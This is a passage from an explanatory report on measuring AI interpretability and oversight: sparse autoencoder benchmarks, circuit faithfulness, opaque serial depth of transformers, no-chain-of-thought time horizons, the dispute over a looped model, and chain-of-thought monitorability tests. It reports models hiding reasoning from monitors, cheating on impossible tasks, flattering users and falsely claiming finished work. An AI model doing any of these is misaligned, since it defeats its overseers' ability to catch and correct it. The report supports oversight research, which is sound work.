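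The most common scores come straight from this trade-off. *Sparsity* is the average number of features that are active at once, and researchers usually aim for 20 to 200. *Reconstruction error* is the average difference between x and x̂. *Loss recovered* is a test of whether the difference matters to the model. Researchers replace the activations with the reconstruction, let the model continue and measure how well it predicts the next token:

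loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_model).

L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_ablated is the loss when all the activations there are set to 0. For example, if these losses were 3, 3.35 and 10, the score would be (10 − 3.35)/(10 − 3) = 6.65/7 = 0.95.

A score of 95% is relative to a model that has had a whole layer's activations wiped out, so it doesn't mean that the autoencoder captured nearly everything the model does. If wiping them out raised the loss to 17 instead of 10, the same autoencoder would score 97.5%. The remaining gap of 0.35 in loss can also be large. It raises the model's perplexity from about 20 to about 29, a relative increase similar to that from GPT-2 to DistilGPT-2, which lost a whole circuit.

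An average also doesn't show which tokens the reconstruction fails on. Suppose the reconstruction is perfect for 19 tokens out of 20 and useless for the other one, where the loss rises from 3 to 10. The average increase is 7/20 = 0.35, so the score is again 95%. If the reconstruction fails on the tokens that need arithmetic, the autoencoder has captured none of the model's ability to work out Mara's change.

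A perfect score would not prove that anyone understands the model. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation with one active feature at a time, because it would have a separate entry for each. It would be like a phrasebook that lists every sentence in a language without explaining the grammar.

A milder version of this problem is *feature absorption*. Because every pig is a mammal, an autoencoder can represent a pig with one active feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal, except pigs" rather than "pig" and "mammal". Someone who labelled the second feature "mammal" would usually be right, but the label would be wrong for every pig. The pressure for sparsity, which should make features easier to interpret, causes this error.

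SAEBench therefore measures eight things, including absorption, automated explanation scores, and whether one or a few features are enough to recognise a concept such as a profession. Karvonen and colleagues tested over 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The Matryoshka design was slightly worse than some others at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts. For most designs, a larger dictionary gave better reconstructions and explanation scores but more absorption. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that combining the scores into a single number would not be meaningful, because the weights would be arbitrary.

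Some of SAEBench's measures turned out to be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who co-authored SAEBench, tested whether its scores improved during training, whether they could distinguish similar autoencoders, and whether some of them matched the ground truth in artificial data with 16,384 known features. Two measures, which delete selected features and look at the effect on simple classifiers, failed several of these tests, and in some settings their scores fell as training went on.

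The other measures were better but still noisy. Only seven of the 34 measures could distinguish four similar autoencoders with any confidence, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. The most reliable alternative used classification tasks from 113 datasets, compared with five in SAEBench's original version. Chanin concludes that the field needs better benchmarks.

Even a reliable score would mainly describe the autoencoder. If the score improves from one model to the next, the new model may be easier to read, or the researchers may have trained a better autoencoder. Chen also cites a finding that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights score well on automated explanation metrics. These transformers have learned nothing, so a high score alone does not show that people understand what a model has learned.

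### How well does a circuit explain behaviour?

Barez and colleagues note that a dictionary of features describes activations in isolation. To explain how a model gets from the question to the answer, researchers look for circuits. They usually measure a circuit by its *faithfulness*, the degree to which the circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance. Haskins and Adams tested the faithfulness of GPT-2's circuit for number sequences by disabling the rest of the model.

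A circuit that contains the whole network is perfectly faithful but explains nothing, so a useful measure must also account for circuit size. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore tests circuits of several sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the score as the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. If two methods both reach 90% faithfulness with half the network, but only one does so with a twentieth of it, that method scores higher.

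The best methods in MIB either estimate each part's influence on the output or learn which parts can be left out of the circuit. In the shared task, a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods helped, as did removing parts whose effect was unstable. These results show progress in finding circuits, but they do not rank models by opacity. Even a small, faithful circuit may carry out a computation that nobody recognises.

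A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how the experimenter disables the rest of the network. Setting activations to 0 may put the model in a state it would never normally reach, while replacing them with averages leaves some information in place. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested small, reasonable variations of this kind on three known circuits, including GPT-2's circuit for names, and often found significantly different scores.

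*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples that define a behaviour with equivalent ones, or paraphrasing the prompts, can produce a substantially different circuit. This complicates comparisons between a teacher and its student. Before concluding that distillation has rearranged a circuit, researchers should search for the circuit several times in the teacher alone to see how much the result varies when the model stays the same.

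More fundamentally, several incompatible explanations of the same network can all be perfectly faithful. Consider a network with two inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is on. It might check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Or it might check for "first without second" and for "second without first", and output 1 if either is true. The two procedures give the same output for all four possible inputs, so we can't tell from the outputs alone which one the network uses.

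Examining a network's internals does not always yield a single explanation of its behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation and test it against the standard criteria. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests perfectly, and one algorithm could match several parts of the network's activations.

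This result can be read in at least two ways. The network may contain redundant machinery, so that more than one explanation is correct, or the tests may be too weak to eliminate the wrong ones. Either way, passing the tests does not prove that an explanation is the only one that can pass. This matters most for predicting what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, because explanations that give the same predictions on all the tested inputs may give different predictions on new ones.

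### Understanding as a shorter proof

Compact proofs test an explanation of a network by how much computation it saves in proving the network's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applied this test to small transformers that read a list of numbers and output the largest. If the list has four whole numbers from 0 to 99, someone who doesn't understand the network can be certain of its accuracy only by running it on all 100⁴ = 100 million lists.

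Suppose someone discovers that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Instead of running the network 100 million times, it may then be enough to do about 10,000 checks: that the larger number in each of the 100 × 100 pairs attracts sufficiently more attention, and that the copying works for each of the 100 numbers.

However, the result is no longer exact. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the procedure as a *verifier*, a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. The verifier has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation does not cover. A good explanation therefore gives a high guarantee with little computation. Researchers have to consider both the guarantee and the computation, since a trivial guarantee of at least 0% accuracy needs no computation.

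This is close to what people usually mean by understanding. A compact proof depends on the same kind of shortening as the one-line formula for the tent network. It also exposes gaps that a plausible story might hide, because a verifier can't check a vague explanation such as "the network compares the numbers".

The main obstacle is small errors that follow no pattern. If ten of them can each move an output by 0.1 in either direction, a worst-case proof has to allow for a total of 1.0. If they were random and independent, they would partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3. These errors build up through a network until the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The 2024 experiments used only one-layer transformers without the neurons that normally follow attention. The paper suggests replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases.

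### Comparing scores across generations

To compare two generations fairly, researchers would need to use the same method and texts for both, and repeat the measurement often enough to know how much the score varies by chance. They would also need a control lineage like the one Gupte and colleagues used.

Both models also have to be able to do the tasks. Karvonen and colleagues found that several of their measures behaved differently in Pythia-160M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. They suspect that the smaller model has weaker representations of concepts such as professions. A successor could therefore score better simply because it had learned the concept being tested.

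| Measure | What it measures | Models tested | Can scores be compared across generations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human prediction | Whether people can tell which image activates a unit more | Nine image networks with up to 89 million weights | Yes, with the same task and images, but testing every unit is expensive |
| Automated explanation scores | How well a model can predict activations from a written explanation | GPT-2 neurons, and features of models with up to 8 billion weights | Only with the same explainer, texts and sampling, and a control with shuffled explanations |
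| Rosetta neurons | How many neurons recur in independently trained models, and how specific they are | Language models up to 30 billion weights, image models up to 5 billion | Partly, if each model has a suitable partner of similar size |
| Sparse autoencoder scores | How accurately a few features rebuild activations, and how well they match known concepts | In SAEBench, language models with 160 million to 9 billion weights | Only if the autoencoders had the same design and training, and with caution even then |
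| Circuit faithfulness | How much of a behaviour a part of the network reproduces | Mostly small language models such as GPT-2, on narrow tasks | Only for tasks both models can do, after checking how much circuits vary within one model |
| Compact proofs | How much an explanation shortens a proof of the model's accuracy | One-layer transformers on a toy task | In principle, for the same task, but the method has yet to work on a realistic model |

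## How much can a model compute without writing it down?

People cannot yet read most of what happens in a model's activations, so the text a model writes is often the best evidence of how it reached an answer. The quality of this evidence depends partly on how much reasoning the model can do before writing anything. A standard transformer can do only a limited amount because of the way information moves through its layers.

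### Why long reasoning passes through text

A transformer produces each token in one *forward pass*, a single run through all its layers. The activations in layer 40 can affect layer 41 at the same position in the text and, through attention, at later positions, but they can't affect layer 39 at any position. In a model with 100 layers, a chain of dependent steps can therefore pass through at most 100 layers, even if the text is a million tokens long. The model can feed a result back to the first layer only by writing a token, which then becomes part of the input.

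Working out Mara's change takes a multiplication and a subtraction, and a large model can do both in one pass. But suppose she then visits 500 shops, and what she buys in each one depends on how much money she has left. If there is no shortcut and each shop takes at least one layer, a 100-layer model can't work out how much she has at the end in a single pass. It has to write down an intermediate result at least four times.

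Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, used this to argue for monitoring what models write. Hard tasks need a working memory, and the chain of thought is the only one in a transformer that allows arbitrarily long reasoning. So for sufficiently difficult tasks, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. They add that people can usually understand this text, because a model that has learned from human writing tends to use words as people do. The need to write out some reasoning follows from the architecture, but the claim that people can understand it is an observation about current models, and that could change if a model came to use words with meanings that nobody else could decode.

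Korbak and colleagues also distinguish the *necessity* of thinking out loud from the *propensity* to do so. A model may write "4 pens cost 12 euros" out of habit, even though it could have found the answer without writing that step. Further training can remove this habit, but the limit on unwritten reasoning stays until someone changes the architecture.

A model that has to write out some of its reasoning could write only the harmless part and do the rest in its activations. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. They expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models become able to do more in a single pass.

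### Depth as the longest chain of operations

The number of layers is only a rough measure of how much a model can do in one pass, because it isn't clear what should count as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a more exact measure, *opaque serial depth*, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through a step that people can read.

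The idea of depth comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. In this field, a circuit is a plan that breaks a calculation into simple operations called *gates*. Interpretability researchers use the word differently, for a part of a trained network. A gate can add or multiply two numbers or pick the larger one, or it can apply a function such as the ReLU to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

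Depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each one needs the result of the one before. If you add 1,024 numbers one at a time, you do 1,023 additions in a row, so the depth is 1,023. If you add them in pairs, you get 512 sums, then 256, and reach the total after 10 rounds. This also takes 1,023 additions, but the depth is only 10. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

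Many circuits can compute the same function f, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define its depth by the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (max over paths P in C of length(P)).

They exclude circuits vastly larger than the network, because a huge table listing the right output for every possible input could make a long computation look short.

The next step is to mark the points that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between readable points. A chain of thought with 1,000 tokens has no more opaque serial depth than a single forward pass, because the count restarts at every token.

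Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so the researchers calculate an upper bound instead. Their algorithm treats the network's own operations as the circuit. It starts at each readable point, follows every path back to the previous readable points, counts the gates on the way and keeps the highest total. Their example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output:

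1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a ReLU, which makes 2 gates.
2. In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1), adds them up in pairs (2) and applies a ReLU (1), which makes 4.
3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them up (2), which makes 3.

The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, but the true depth is lower. This network turns one number into another, and its graph consists of straight pieces. The rules allow any such function as a single gate, so the definition, taken literally, gives the network a depth of 1. The same is true of the tent network with its 1,024 pieces. A network with thousands of inputs has no such easy shortcut, but the example shows that a high bound may just mean that nobody has found a shallower circuit. A low bound still limits what a model can do without writing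 anything down.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound | Bound at the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8·log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10·log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16·log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20·log₂ T | 11,662 |

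The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length affects depth even less. Doubling it adds 8 gates to the smallest model's depth, because attention has to add up twice as many numbers, which takes one more round each time. The researchers published a program that calculates such bounds in seconds from a model's design, before training. Its results for Gemma 3 are 27 to 29% higher than those they worked out by hand.

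### Designs that need less text

A written token carries far less information than the activations used to choose it. Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so one token can convey at most 18 bits. The activations behind that choice are 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits in all. Developers therefore have a reason to let a model pass its activations on directly instead of reducing them to a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare several designs by how their opaque serial depth grows with the number of layers L, the size of the activations D and the number of tokens T.

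The last column of the table assumes 100 layers, activations of 16,384 numbers, a text of 1,048,576 tokens and 1,000 steps of latent reasoning. It leaves out constant factors, so only the differences in scale are meaningful.

| Design | How information gets back to earlier layers | Depth grows in proportion to | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Only through written tokens | L × (log T + log D) | 3,400 |
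| Recurrent network | Only through written tokens, but a layer can pass its state along the whole text | (L + T) × log D | 14.7 million |
| Latent chain of thought | The last layer's activations become the next input | L × latent steps × (log T + log D) | 3.4 million |
| Black-box memory | The model saves activations and reads them back in later sessions | No limit in these terms | Unlimited |

In a latent chain of thought, the model might pass on a list of activations where it would otherwise have written "12". Meta's COCONUT is the best-known design of this kind. With black-box memory, the depth of unwritten computation has no fixed limit, because a model can read an entry, work on it, save the result, and repeat this the next day. If the model keeps its notes as readable text, memory adds nothing to that depth.

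The figure for recurrent networks is a worst case. Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, updates a hidden state token by token when it runs, but its updates are simple enough to combine in pairs, like the 1,024 numbers in the sum. Depth depends on the function, not on how a computer carries it out, so Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

### Who decides what is readable?

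All these numbers depend on which steps count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a step's contents. The other is to look at the training. A step's contents should make sense to people if training rewarded little besides imitating human writing or pleasing human readers. Ordinary written chains of thought meet this condition, but less clearly after a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards text for leading to the right answer whether or not anyone can follow it.

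The second approach is the basis of a more specific measure from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a step as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- The outputs are still limited to that material, which rules out raw activations and newly invented symbols.
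- Developers have not trained the model to treat the outputs as a code for something else, such as another model's activations.

They call the depth between such steps *NLS depth*, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. They also use more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one. For a standard transformer with L layers, activations of size d and a text of S tokens, the result is roughly

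NLS depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Most of the depth comes from adding long lists of numbers. Each layer has four successive sums whose length depends on d, and one sum over the tokens of the text. The 17 covers the remaining operations in a typical design.

A model with 100 layers and activations of 16,384 (2¹⁴) numbers, reading a text of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) tokens, has a depth of about 9,300. Each layer contributes 4 × 14 + 20 + 17 = 93. Doubling the length of the text would add only 100 to the total depth. A *looped transformer*, which sends the activations through the same layers more than once before it writes a token, would have a depth of 18,600 with two loops. Without loops but with 1,000 steps of latent reasoning, the depth would be 9.3 million.

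These numbers aren't comparable with those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because the gates differ. For Gemma 3 1B at its maximum text length, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 instead of 4,490. One of their gates can multiply two activations by fixed weights, add the results and apply a ReLU, which takes three gates under the older rules. They can also pack two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit input. A company could therefore appear to halve its model's depth by switching definitions.

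### Depth in open models has grown slowly

Sheffield and colleagues calculated the NLS depth of models whose designs are public. None of the models that reason in text had a depth above 17,000. Depth mostly follows the number of layers. It has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights (the weights a model uses for each token), so a model with 16 times as many active weights is only about twice as deep.

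Depth should also grow slowly over time. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. The best use of that power is to increase the number of active weights in proportion to its square root, so depth would grow with its eighth root. That is 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22, or 22% a year, which doubles depth every three to four years. Running the layers twice would double it immediately. At 22% a year, standard models would take over 30 years to match the thousandfold increase from 1,000 latent steps.

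Two open models are much deeper than their number of layers suggests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a small normalisation procedure many times at two points in each of its 61 layers. Each set of repetitions adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. The procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't be doing any hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues regard the added depth as a flaw in their definition. Without these procedures, the deepest remaining path is 25% shorter.

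They take the other exception, Kimi-K3, more seriously because it uses a form of attention that carries a hidden state along the text, similar to Mamba's but somewhat deeper. They find this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from ordinary layers. So NLS depth can distinguish a standard model from one that reasons in its activations for thousands of steps, but a twofold difference between two models may mean little.

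### What the measure leaves out on purpose

Sheffield and colleagues wanted developers to be able to work out a model's NLS depth before training it, so the measure excludes anything that only becomes apparent during or after training. The depth stays the same if reinforcement learning turns the chain of thought into a garble of half-words and foreign phrases, or if developers penalise long answers until the model learns to do three steps of arithmetic in one pass. How well people can follow the text has to be measured separately.

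Distillation doesn't count towards NLS depth either, which matters for recursive development. Suppose a model that reasons in its activations for thousands of steps writes the training data for an ordinary transformer. The student gets a low NLS depth because it passes only text from one token to the next, but it may have learned something it could not have worked out by itself. Sheffield and colleagues are particularly worried about *steganography*, which is hiding a message in innocent-looking text. They suggest companies should report when they distil from a model with high depth.

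For the same reason, the measure does not count the work of an earlier model that writes training code or adjusts a successor's weights, as long as that model works through readable text. Depth limits only how much unwritten reasoning can go into one token, so ten generations of models could all have a depth of 9,300 while people gradually lost track of how the models were built.

The measure also gives about the same value to one long line of hidden reasoning as to a thousand parallel lines of the same length. A group of AI agents that sent each other activations could do far more hidden computation than one agent with the same depth. For this case, Sheffield and colleagues propose also measuring the total computation in a system whose parts communicate without readable text.

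### One model with two depths

The choice of what counts as readable can change the result greatly. DiffusionGemma, a Google model from 2026, fills a whole *canvas* of token positions with random tokens and then revises them all together, up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and a list of numbers for each position. The list is an average of the representations of all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives "8" a probability of 60% and "9" 40%, the list is a 60/40 mixture of their representations.

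In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the model's opaque serial depth under both assumptions. If people can't read these mixtures, all 48 revisions count as one computation with a bound of 608,016. That is 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for the comparable Gemma 4 model, which writes from left to right. If people can read them, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would typically reduce the higher bound to about a third of its size.

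Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested whether the mixtures are readable. They removed every token with a probability below 3%, which leaves at most 33 tokens per position, and the model did just as well on mathematics, science and programming tests. The remaining tokens were mostly guesses at the final text. Even in the first revisions, over 85% of them matched or resembled a final token at the same position or one nearby. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens also preserved performance, but many of those had no recognisable connection to the text. These unrelated tokens may have been noise, although the researchers couldn't rule out that they carried hidden information.

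This is good evidence that the mixtures are mostly readable in this model, but it doesn't settle how to classify the design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would generally accept mixtures of tokens as readable. Sheffield and colleagues reject them because no model encounters such mixtures in human writing, so they count DiffusionGemma as deep whatever the tests show. Their rule doesn't reflect evidence that a finished model is readable, but it also won't need revising if more reinforcement learning makes the same mixtures harder to read.

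Even someone who can read every intermediate state may not understand how one leads to the next. Engels and colleagues asked a model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. After four revisions the answer was 9. As the model developed the reasoning further down the canvas, it changed the answer to 8, for the squares of 21 to 28. The final text gives the answer before the explanation, although the model had worked out the explanation first.

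In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but replace any final digit 3 with "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms and then replaced it, so a digit it needed for the calculation doesn't appear in the answer.

Such cases don't seem to make the model much harder to monitor so far. Other AI models detected particular behaviour about as well from DiffusionGemma's text as from Gemma 4's. But the texts in these tests ran over many canvases, and DiffusionGemma completes each canvas before it begins the next, so much of its reasoning was in the usual order.

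The Gemma 4 figures also show that a modest difference in the bounds may mean little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested that *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones, but their example had 28 layers and the model they compared it with had 48. In the Gemma 4 family, the mixture-of-experts model has the higher bound, at 21,235 compared with 13,750 for the ordinary model, even though the ordinary model has more weights overall.

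### How far models get without a chain of thought

A model's depth limits how much it can reason without writing anything down, but the model may not come close to that limit. Researchers therefore also test what models can do when they have to answer immediately. They usually report a *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model gets right half the time.

Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* puts Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems without a chain of thought. It estimates that the horizon was doubling every nine months, based only on Anthropic's leading models. At that pace, a model released ten months after Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of about 7.5 minutes.

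GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems to be well ahead of this trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes a test with 37 sets of tasks from *Think Fast*, an earlier study by Gould and colleagues, including logic puzzles, programming and spotting sabotage in code. The estimated time horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the older GPT-5.5. The paper also mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute arrived at 30 minutes for mathematics alone. *Think Fast*, with data up to April 2026, had predicted that horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

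The estimate is less solid than it looks. Astra answered at least 98% of the questions correctly in ten of the sets, so the tests were too easy to show where it begins to fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the central estimate from 150 minutes to 19. Leaving out the sets that were too easy gave 9 minutes instead. One reader objected that the data don't support a score of zero on every longer task, and show only that the horizon is above 8 minutes. The range for GPT-5.5, from under 1 minute to 62, is also wide enough to cover all of Astra's.

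The scores on individual tasks are better evidence of a change, because they don't depend on imaginary tests. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points.

| Task, answered without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
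| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Spotting sabotage from an agent's actions alone | 56% | 54% |

The chain of look-ups is the closest of these to Mara's tour of the shops, because each result determines where to look next. Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups without a mistake, but it barely improved on sudoku, which also takes people many steps.

Models can also gain from text that contains no reasoning. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 points. The added text gives the model 500 more positions at which to work on the problem in parallel, while the number of layers stays the same. Opaque serial depth therefore barely changes, even though the model does more work in its activations, and a person reading the text would see none of that work.

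### The dispute over Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of Astra as a looped transformer, also known as *recurrent depth*. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) describes the report and the reactions to it. Looping can make a model cheaper to run because it reuses the same weights. More of the reasoning also takes place before the model writes a token.

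Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He and other OpenAI researchers criticised the publication for causing undue alarm, and said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Sheffield and colleagues quote his most specific statement, that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

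If this is accurate, Astra is nowhere near a model that reasons in its activations for thousands of steps. A model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary one with 120, and there is no obvious reason it would be harder to monitor. But outsiders can't calculate much from the statement, because OpenAI never published GPT-4's design. The statement also compares Astra with a model from 2023 rather than with its immediate predecessor. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If the last one had two thirds of GPT-4's depth, Astra could be three times as deep as its predecessor and the statement would still be true.

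Many critics worried more about what might follow Astra than about Astra itself. Several safety researchers told Kahn that OpenAI's example could make the technique normal, leading other companies to adopt it and take it further until nobody could follow how their models reason. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

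The worry about precedent is plausible because loops are easier to add than layers. Developers have to train a new, larger network to make an ordinary model twice as deep. Some looped designs can vary the number of loops from one token to the next, so their developers may be able to increase the depth of a model they have already trained. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because extra loops help only if the model has learned to use them.

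Astra's results without a chain of thought are consistent with greater depth, but they don't prove it. Better training could also teach a model to make fuller use of the layers it has. Astra's gain was large in look-ups and small in sudoku, which doesn't clearly favour either explanation. OpenAI's own tests found Astra's chain of thought much harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think added depth may have contributed a good deal to this, but they call the cause unclear.

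Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. His statement about GPT-4 does not specify how many loops Astra uses, whether OpenAI trained it to use more, or what the loops can read. Transformers save the activations of earlier tokens so that attention can use them again. In the simplest looped design, the first loop at a new token reads only what the first loop saved at earlier tokens. In a variant that Sheffield and colleagues describe, it can also read what later loops saved. A line of reasoning could then continue from the last loop at one token to the first loop at the next without passing through the text. The depth would grow with every token, even if the model never used more than two loops per token.

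## How well can people follow the reasoning a model writes, and is that changing?

Current models have to write out some of their reasoning on hard tasks, but that text isn't necessarily useful to readers. In OpenAI's models it became noticeably less useful during 2026, mostly because chains of thought were very short or missing. There is less evidence that the remaining text became harder to read.

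### Legible, faithful and monitorable

A chain of thought is *legible* if people can make sense of the words. It is *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its answer. It is *monitorable* to the degree that a monitor can use it to predict something about the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. The monitor is usually another AI model, but it can be a person.

Suppose Mara's question comes with a note that a teacher thinks the answer is 8. A model might copy the 8 from the note and then write "4 pens cost 12 euros, and 20 − 12 = 8." The text is legible and the arithmetic is right, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the note, so a monitor could not tell from it that the model had relied on the note. Another model might work out the answer in a private shorthand, which would be faithful but illegible. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025)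 gives the example of a faithful chain of thought in French, which is no use to a monitor that doesn't know French.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats unfaithful, encoded and illegible reasoning as separate threats. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes two links, one from a model's internal computation to the text and one from the text to the monitor, each with its own limits.

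Guan and colleagues argue that developers rarely need to establish faithfulness. A monitor can observe only part of what a model does, so in practice developers need to know whether it catches the behaviour they are looking for. This is reasonable for a company that wants to stop cheating, but a monitor could recognise cheating from a telltale phrase without anyone understanding the model's reasoning any better. A high monitorability score shows that a particular property is visible, but the rest of the reasoning may still be opaque.

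### Testing whether a monitor notices

To score a monitor, researchers need to know what the model really did, and usually they don't. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI designed three kinds of evaluation to work around this problem.

An *intervention* evaluation adds something to the model's input and checks whether the answers change. For example, a multiple-choice question might come with a hint that a professor chose D. If the model picks D more often with the hint than without it, the hint must have caused the increase, and the monitor has to detect its influence.

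A *process* evaluation uses problems that have only a few known methods of solution. In one problem, a particle called a muon travels 1,000 metres before it decays, and the model has to work out its speed from its average lifetime. Experts listed three ways to do this. A model that gets the right answer has almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find that method in the model's written reasoning.

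An *outcome-property* evaluation tests whether the monitor can predict something about the result. For example, if researchers set an impossible programming task and the model's code still passes all the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to spot this.

The score is called *g-mean²*:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case has a TPR of 1 but a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that flags cases by coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

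Guan and colleagues chose g-mean² because some models misbehave more often than others. A common alternative, F1, combines the share of cheating that the monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are justified. With the same rates of 0.8 and 0.9, g-mean² is 0.72 however often the model cheats, but F1 falls from 0.84 if the model cheats half the time to 0.59 if it cheats a tenth of the time. Under F1, a better-behaved successor would look harder to monitor even though the monitor worked just as well on it.

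Intervention evaluations need a more lenient sensitivity score, because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must be responsible for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71%. A monitor therefore gets a perfect sensitivity score if it flags at least 71% of the answers that match the hint. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, the monitor can miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still get a perfect score.

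In process evaluations, Guan and colleagues set the true negative rate (TNR) to 1, because a model that gets the wrong answer may have used a valid method but made an arithmetic error. A monitor that always reported a valid method would then get a perfect score, so they test the monitors separately on handwritten counterexamples.

### What made the 2025 models easier to monitor

Models with longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and monitors that saw all three usually did best.

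The main exceptions were cases where misbehaviour took little thought. In one set of tasks, the model's tools failed, and it could mislead the user just by claiming to have finished the job. Some of these lies left no trace in the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the research, also reports very low scores on a test of whether a monitor can tell when a model is agreeing with a user to please them.

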